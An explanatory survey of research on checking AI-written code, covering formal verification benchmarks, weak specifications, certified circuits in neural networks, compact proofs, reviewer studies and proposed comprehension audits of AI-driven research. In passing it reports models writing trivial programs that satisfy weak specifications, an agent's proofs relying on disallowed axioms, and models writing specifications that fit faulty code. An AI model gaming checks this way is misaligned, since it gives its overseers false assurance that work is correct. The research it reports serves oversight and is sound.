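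This saves little work for `total`, because the specification is almost a copy of the code. It saves much more for a sorting function, because a fast implementation can be long and complicated, but the specification only has to require that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input.

### Models that write verified code

Writing such proofs used to take far more work than writing the program. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

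| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| At least one of the nine | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures are those in the second row, so they are higher than what a user of one model would have got. The tasks also differed somewhat between languages. *AlgoVeri* (2026) removed this difference by using matching specifications, and still found Dafny easiest for models.

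These numbers are now out of date. In the 2025 tests, at least one model solved 25.4% of the Lean tasks from VERINA, a set of 189 small programming problems. By October 2026, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) had reported resolving all 189 with an off-the-shelf model. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the newer one also counts tasks where the system proved that the claim was false.

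*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports proofs of every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The researchers verify code for customers and don't yet know how well the result carries over to that work, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

A reviewer who relies on a checker should also look at the list of axioms a proof uses, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 5 on part of a benchmark of software proofs. The agent solved 100 tasks under the benchmark's own rules but only 89 under a stricter count that excludes proofs using disallowed axioms.

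*Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software repositories, gives no credit for proving only some of a project's specifications. Easy specifications can inflate a partial score, and an unproven specification may mean that the code is wrong.

### Specifications that allow the wrong program

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. Suppose the postcondition for `total` were just

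0 ≤ r ≤ price × qty × 1.2.

This is much easier to read and is true of the correct program, but it is also true of the version with 0.09 and of a program that always returns 0. Similarly, a sorting specification that requires only ordered output accepts a program that returns an empty list.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and a further 15% were poor translations from another language. When a Dafny specification allowed a trivial program, the models tended to write one.

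The word "verified" can mean even less. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system that has a model write Dafny code before translating it to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of short problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. The prompt for that system supplied test cases that Dafny checks only when the program runs, so the verifier had established such things as termination but not that the answers were right. (Vempaty and colleagues emphasise a lower figure: 1.9% of the accepted programs have a postcondition that refers to a separately defined specification. But their check also rejects useful postconditions written directly in the method, so the 94.7% is more informative.)

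They then tested their own system, which requires a reference to a separate specification, and 11% to 15% of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. A weak or mistaken specification probably explains most of these failures, but a faulty test or translation could explain some.

Writing the specification is now the harder part. Vempaty and colleagues' system succeeded in 7.8% of attempts on VeriContest's LeetCode problems when it had to produce everything from a plain description. The best earlier result they cite was 5.5%. By contrast, the complete set of Lean proofs for the same benchmark started from specifications that people could already check.

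A model that writes both the code and the specification can also make the same mistake in both. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement alongside code that violated it. The models wrote a well-formed specification consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Wrong specifications that let faulty code pass were more often based on the code's behavior than too weak to rule out the error. For `total`, a specification based on the code would have a postcondition containing 0.09, which the faulty program satisfies.

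One remedy is to test the specification on examples with known answers. For two items at 50 each, a British customer and the coupon, the correct price is 108 and the faulty program returns 10.8. The weak postcondition accepts both prices, so it isn't enough. Such tests take little effort, but they find only the gaps that the chosen examples expose.

### Circuits with a guarantee over a region

There are also verifiers for neural networks, which try to prove that no input in a given region leads to a given kind of bad output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, February 2026) uses one to find circuits that provably match the full network on infinitely many inputs.

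Their first guarantee covers a region of inputs. Let *f* be the network, *C* the circuit and α the fixed values that replace everything outside it. For a region *Z* and a tolerance δ, the guarantee is

|*f_C*(*z*; α) − *f*(*z*)| ≤ δ for every *z* in *Z*.

In the experiments, *Z* contains every image that differs from one of three test images by at most ε in each pixel. In the classification tasks, the two outputs are logits for the correct class, so the circuit can satisfy the guarantee and still choose a different class from the network. The tolerance is also fairly loose. On two of the datasets, it allows a change of 2 in one logit, which changes the ratio between two classes' probabilities by a factor of about seven.

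The second guarantee covers the choice of replacement values, which can greatly change an ordinary faithfulness score. The images stay fixed, the components outside the circuit may take any values that they take in the full network for some input in *Z*, and the outputs must still stay within δ.

To check the first guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, which allows a tighter bound on how far their outputs differ. For example, suppose the network computes 1.9*x* + 0.1 and the circuit computes 2*x*, with *x* between 0.4 and 0.6. Their separate ranges, 0.86 to 1.24 and 0.8 to 1.2, allow a difference of up to 0.44. But the difference at the same *x* is 0.1 − 0.1*x*, which is at most 0.06. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the joint network's output and splits the input region into smaller cases if the bounds are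 too loose.

The search works like ACDC, but it considers whole components and removes one only if the guarantee still holds without it. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues also ran the search with each removal tested only on the three images.

| Network's task | Components | Circuit size, tested on images | Of these, share that hold over the region | Circuit size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
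|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The search method ensures that the certified circuits hold over the region in every case, so the more useful finding is that they need only a few more components than those from the ordinary search. The comparison probably favors the new method too much, because it used only three images and a search that also sampled nearby images might have done better. The ordinary search took less than half a second per circuit.

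The results for replacement values were similar. Only 33–63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation stayed within the tolerance over the full range of replacements. Certifying a circuit for the photo network took about 90 minutes.

A wider region makes the circuit larger. On the digits, raising ε from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the average certified circuit from 14.5 of 31 neurons to 28.8, which leaves out only about two neurons.

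### Four meanings of minimal

Hadad and colleagues also prove how small their circuits are, and distinguish four standards for smallness. Their example network takes two binary inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and combines the outputs of six components by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Component *v*₁ outputs *x*₂, *v*₂ and *v*₃ both output *x*₁, and *v*₄ and *v*₅ both output *x*₁ XOR *x*₂. The sixth always outputs 0. The two matching pairs cancel, so the network outputs *x*₂.

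| Standard | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is necessary | *v*₁ to *v*₅ |
| Locally minimal | No single component can go | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No group of components can go | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit exists | *v*₁ |

Local minimality is the same as the 1-minimality of ddmin. In the second row, removing *v*₂ or *v*₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves *v*₁, which is enough.

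This trap disappears if adding components to a working circuit can never break it. A single pass through the components then gives a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that their two guarantees together can ensure this. If a circuit works whatever values the other components take, it still works when one of them is given its true value. The proof requires every combination of values that the components can take separately to count as possible. Real networks may not meet this requirement because their components often vary together.

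One way to look for the smallest circuit is to find groups of components whose joint removal breaks the behaviour. Any working circuit must include at least one member of each group, so the size of the smallest set that meets this condition is a lower limit on circuit size. In some runs on the digits, the ordinary search had already found a circuit of that size.

### Compact proofs

The certified circuits show that a reduction matches a network near a few images. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an understanding of a network to prove how accurate it is over all its inputs. The networks are small transformers with one attention head and no MLP, which read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

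There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so one proof is simply to run them all. A shorter proof needs some knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copies what it attends to. They turned different amounts of this knowledge into 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks. Three of them gave these averages:

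| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second strategy checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, the network must answer 50 on the input 7, 3, 50, 20 if it answers 50 on every simpler input that keeps 50 as the maximum and 20 in last place, and fills the other places from the same four numbers. This follows from how a single attention head averages its inputs. The proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than running the network on every input.

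Numbers well below the maximum get little attention, so the third strategy groups them and uses the worst case for what the head copies from them. This saves more work but lowers the proved accuracy to 70.2%, although the networks are right on 99.92% of inputs.

Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter where the explanation fitted the network better. For example, some proofs approximate the attention scores as depending only on the size of each number, and these gave the tightest bounds on networks where that approximation was most accurate. A proof can therefore also test an explanation, since a proof based on an inaccurate explanation has to allow for larger errors.

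Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle. If four steps each have an error of up to 10%, the combined error can reach 46% (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). With 48 such steps, the result can be off by a factor of about 97. In practice many of the errors would cancel, but a proof can't rely on this without an explanation of why they cancel. With one of their strategies, Gross and colleagues could prove an accuracy of only 0.0003% for networks that are almost always right. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

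Later work has mostly developed the idea as a way to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle build a proof from a crosscoder, a set of features shared by several layers of a network. The proof's error grows when several features act on the same MLP neuron, and the paper uses this error to measure how much features interact.

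### The gap to deployed language models

All of these networks are tiny compared with the language models people use. Going by their layer sizes, Gross and colleagues' transformers have about 8,300 weights each, and the largest of Hadad and colleagues' networks has about 270,000. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is small for a deployed language model, is about a million times the size of one of Gross and colleagues' transformers and 30,000 times the size of Hadad and colleagues' largest network.

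The range of inputs is also far larger. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens, compared with 16.8 million inputs for the number task. A region around an image has no obvious counterpart for text, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a prompt. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve, but acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the most capable models.

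## Whether reduced views help people find faults

A reduced view can be short and correct but still not help a reviewer find faults. Researchers can test this directly by having some people look for faults with the reduced view and others without it.

In an early experiment on slicing, published in 1982, Mark Weiser had programmers debug unfamiliar programs and then say which pieces of code they recognised. They recognised slices related to the fault even though the lines of each slice were scattered through the program. This suggests that programmers already trace dependences in their heads while debugging, but it does not show whether a slice from a tool helps them find faults. Two later studies of slicing tools also leave that open, because Sridharan and colleagues counted the statements that a simulated programmer would read, and Badihi and Rubin asked people which statements seemed relevant.

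### Showing the values from a run

A live-programming editor shows the values of variables next to each line of code and updates them after every edit. Like a dynamic slice, the display describes one run of the program. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this display helps people judge AI-written code.

The 17 participants were 15 students and two professional engineers. Eight had live values, and nine had a Run button and a panel for the program's output. Everyone got five ready-made AI suggestions for each of two tasks, with ten minutes per task:

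- **Letter pairs.** Find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string. If there is a tie, return the pair that comes first alphabetically. None of the suggestions was right.
- **Dog data.** Compute statistics from a table about dogs, filling gaps with the average for the dog's size. Two suggestions were right.

Ferdowsi and colleagues counted accepting a wrong suggestion as over-reliance on the AI, and running out of time while still checking as under-reliance.

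| | With live values (8 people) | Without (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, letter pairs | 0 | 3 |
| Under-reliance, dog data | 0 | 3 |

They conclude that live values can reduce both problems, but neither difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.206 for each task). Three of the 17 people failed each task, and if failures were random, all three would land in the same group about 21% of the time. One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had them. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But this count combines two opposite mistakes, and nobody planned it before seeing the data.

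The participants' behavior makes the benefit more believable. The faulty letter-pair suggestions mostly worked but handled ties wrongly. Five of the eight people with live values noticed this because they could see several pairs with the same count. Only one person in the other group found the fault that way. Of the three who accepted a faulty suggestion, one never ran the code, and the other two ran only one suggestion. One of those two also relied on a code comment saying that ties were resolved alphabetically.

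The live values revealed the problem only because the test string contained a tie. Without a tie, the faulty code would have returned the right answer and every value would have looked normal. Similarly, the values from `total(50, 2, "UK", None)` are the same with or without the mistyped discount on line 5. Values from a few chosen inputs can't show a reviewer which other inputs to try.

Participants seem to have understood this limit. Some assumed that the dog code had to work only on the table in front of them, but that the letter-pair code had to work on any string. They spent a median of 32% of their time reading suggestions for the letter pairs, compared with 17% for the dog data.

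### Reading an assertion in place of the code

A reviewer could instead read a statement that covers every input. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a condition is false. A condition on a function's result is called a postcondition, as in formal specifications. Some researchers have proposed that language models write such assertions so that people can review a line or two instead of the whole function.

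In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, could judge postconditions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each participant saw ten short functions with postconditions and judged whether each postcondition described its function correctly. Participants could assume that the function itself was right. The functions came from a set of 26, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition.

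Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both, and was no higher when they were right.

In the most extreme example, a function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it returns [1], but the incorrect postcondition requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of people shown this postcondition recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those shown the correct one accepted it.

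These rates make a reviewer's approval weak evidence that an assertion is correct. Reviewers like these would approve 73.9% of correct assertions and 51.0% of incorrect ones. If half of a set of assertions were wrong, about 59% of the approved ones would be correct, compared with 50% without review. Participants were also faster to accept an incorrect postcondition (97 seconds on average) than to recognise one as incorrect (123 seconds).

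Kaufman and Murali had not planned to study this gap, so its exact size is less certain than a preregistered result would be. They had preregistered hypotheses about comments, expecting a plain-language explanation to help if it was good enough. Each postcondition therefore came with either no comment or one of four kinds. Here is what the four could look like for a postcondition requiring the result of `total` to be at least 0 and at most price × quantity × 1.2:

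| Comment | Compared with the postcondition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | means the same | "The result is at least 0 and at most 1.2 times price times quantity." |
| Under-specified | leaves something out | "The result is never negative." |
| Over-specified | adds something | "The result is above 0 and at most 1.2 times price times quantity." |
| Incorrect | does both | "The result is above 0." |

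Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment. Participants did worst with under-specified comments, judging 54.3% of postconditions correctly, compared with 62.7% with no comment. That difference may be chance, but accuracy with under-specified comments was significantly lower than with exact comments (*p* = 0.037, not corrected for the number of tests). Under-specified comments also raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. People who review from an incomplete summary may likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

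The researchers had ten more developers think aloud while judging five postconditions each, to see how people reach these judgements. The developers did well when they could compare the postcondition with the function's description clause by clause, for example when the postcondition left out a requirement that the inputs be whole numbers. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition to be wrong, they worked through an input that would break it. But they mostly did this to confirm a suspicion they already had, so a wrong postcondition that looked plausible could escape this check.

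Reviewers of verified code face the same task when they read a specification. Testing the specification on known examples would help them too. For instance, an example with duplicates immediately exposes the faulty postcondition for shared elements.

### Predicting what a network will do

A comparable experiment on circuits or attribution graphs would give one group the explanation and another group only sample outputs. Both groups would then predict the model's answers to new prompts.

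In weaker tests, Wang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues each used a circuit to correctly predict inputs on which the model would fail. But the people who made the predictions had also built the circuits, and nobody tried the same task without a circuit. Birardi and Paulo showed that changing labelled features can change a model's answer, but they didn't test whether the labels help a reader predict that answer.

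A high faithfulness score can't replace such an experiment. The hand-made indirect-object circuit scores highly but doesn't reproduce most of GPT-2's errors, so even someone who understood it perfectly would fail to predict them. The comparison would also have to give both groups equal time. If an analyst needs two hours to read an attribution graph, the other group should get two hours to try prompts on the model.

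### Why a short view can mislead

In a May 2026 blog post, *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis uses ideas from psychology to explain the difficulty. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. When an AI-written change has already passed its tests, nothing forces the reviewer to understand it before approving it.

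Reviewers may also think they understand a program when they don't. People think they understand how things work in much more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original study, students had to explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers, and Spinellis suggests that the illusion also applies to algorithms and software designs. A short, tidy view could strengthen it, because following ten lines easily can feel like understanding the whole program.

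Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check less, leads to two kinds of error. People may accept a wrong suggestion from the system, like the participant who believed the comment about ties, or they may miss a problem because the system didn't point it out.

Reduced views make the second error especially likely, because they always leave things out. Reviewers can check the lines they see, but they have to trust the tool about the rest. Spot checks of the hidden lines help only if the tool makes many mistakes. If it has hidden 1,000 lines and one of them matters, reading ten at random gives a 1% chance of finding it.

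Spinellis argues, without presenting new data, that junior programmers are more at risk because people with less skill tend to overestimate their ability. This prediction has not held up so far. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience or Python skill predicted accuracy, although their test used only short functions.

### Directing reviewers' attention

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 57% of those asked had used AI-generated comments to understand a pull request or guide their attention. A quarter had used AI to rank the changes within a pull request, and 13% to rank pull requests against each other. Some interviewees had used AI to show how the changes were connected by control flow or dependencies, much as a slicer does.

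Most respondents (78%) said AI improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it made them worse. But at least half the time, 54% found that AI comments missed important issues, and 46% worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Respondents named helpful strategies for most problems with AI review, but not for over-reliance. These answers are opinions, so they can't show whether reviewers caught more faults.

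Other researchers are designing tools for large changes. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues worked with 17 practitioners on how to review AI-written changes that span several files. In the first workshop, participants sorted the difficulties into four groups and voted on which were dangerous. Trust received 12 of the 17 votes, partly because an AI agent presents all its code with the same apparent confidence, so reviewers can't tell which parts need more care.

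Seven of the practitioners helped design a three-level workflow. The reviewer starts with an overview of the change, then moves to single files and then to snippets of code. The design includes risk ratings for files and individual lines.

Heander and colleagues showed an animated prototype in a survey and kept 43 of the 97 responses, discarding the rest because they appeared to come from language models. Of these 43 respondents, 63% expected the design to reduce their overall review effort, and 52% expected to spend less effort deciding what to trust. Nobody used the prototype to review real code, and about a third of the respondents had taken part in the earlier workshops, which may have made them more favourable.

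Risk ratings could make reviewers miss more faults if the ratings are wrong, because people will spend less time on lines marked safe. A good test would be to plant faults in those lines and check whether reviewers who see the ratings find fewer of them than reviewers who don't.

In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals about how they decide what to check and why. The interviews may explain how people choose where to look, but they won't measure how many faults people find.

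### Review rates and review comments

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs of declining attention in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared merged pull requests from early 2024 with those from October 2025 to June 2026.

Human review rates mostly held up. Among pull requests with no sign of AI use, the share that someone other than the author had reviewed stayed near 80%. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap depends on how one averages. These are the rates for June 2026:

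| | No sign of AI | Signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Every pull request counts equally | 78.8% | 71.2% |
| Repositories weighted by number of core contributors | 78.2% | 78.1% |

For example, suppose a project with ten contributors reviews 80 of its 100 AI-assisted pull requests, and a project with one contributor reviews 40 of its 100. Counting every pull request equally gives a review rate of 60%. Weighting each project by its number of contributors gives (10 × 80% + 1 × 40%) / 11, or 76%. The gap in the real data therefore probably comes from repositories that merge many AI-assisted pull requests relative to their number of contributors. The comparison is also imprecise because much AI use leaves no visible sign.

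The rate did fall for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, from about 50% in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, it fell only to 44%. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by pull request volume alone, so some may not use AI.

Comments fell more widely. In early 2024, human reviewers left 3.96 comments per 1,000 changed lines on the ordinary pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, they left 1.82 on those with no sign of AI and 1.44 on those with signs of it. Bodkin and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of reduced attention.

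However, more than half of the fall reflects longer changes. Their figures imply that the average reviewed pull request without signs of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600. Comments per reviewed pull request fell only from about 1.45 to 1.10, and pull requests with signs of AI received about the same number, 1.11. Longer changes may contain more generated or repetitive code that needs no comment, so attention could have dropped less than the headline figures suggest.

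### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits of work at AI companies. Independent auditors would select a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They would then question the people who directed the work and accepted its results about what they understand, even if AI did most of it.

The meeting resembles an oral examination. Participants get short notice, and they may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or produce answers. They don't each have to know everything, but for every important aspect at least one of them must understand it. The required depth comes in three tiers:

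| Tier | What it covers | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | design, how the software behaves, the process followed | thorough knowledge |
| Familiarity | main findings, analysis of results | good knowledge and appropriate care |
| Limited | model internals, root causes of model behaviour | no more than the industry generally knows |

If a team fails, the company has to pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the company suspends the unit's authority to release anything and withdraws the affected releases. The company does not discipline individuals, so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

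A fictional case in the paper shows what an audit might catch. A team built a tool that ranks trained models and automatically forwards the best one. The team lead explains the design well and states that the ranking excludes runs that ended early. When the auditor asks to see this in the code, they find that the tool instead keeps those runs and fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A model could therefore be ranked on tests that were never run on it. The team fails the audit, although a person had reviewed every pull request.

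Auditors would examine only a sample of contributions. If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Audits are therefore better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than a single badly understood component.

Nobody has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot to find out whether auditors agree on grades and how long the audits take, but such a pilot would not show whether teams that pass let fewer faults through. They also cite experiments in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more carefully, so the prospect of an audit might itself improve review.

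Model internals are in the lowest tier, so a team could pass by explaining its training code in detail even if it couldn't explain why the trained model answers one request and refuses another. Bodkin and colleagues set the standard that low because current knowledge of deep learning doesn't allow a stricter one.
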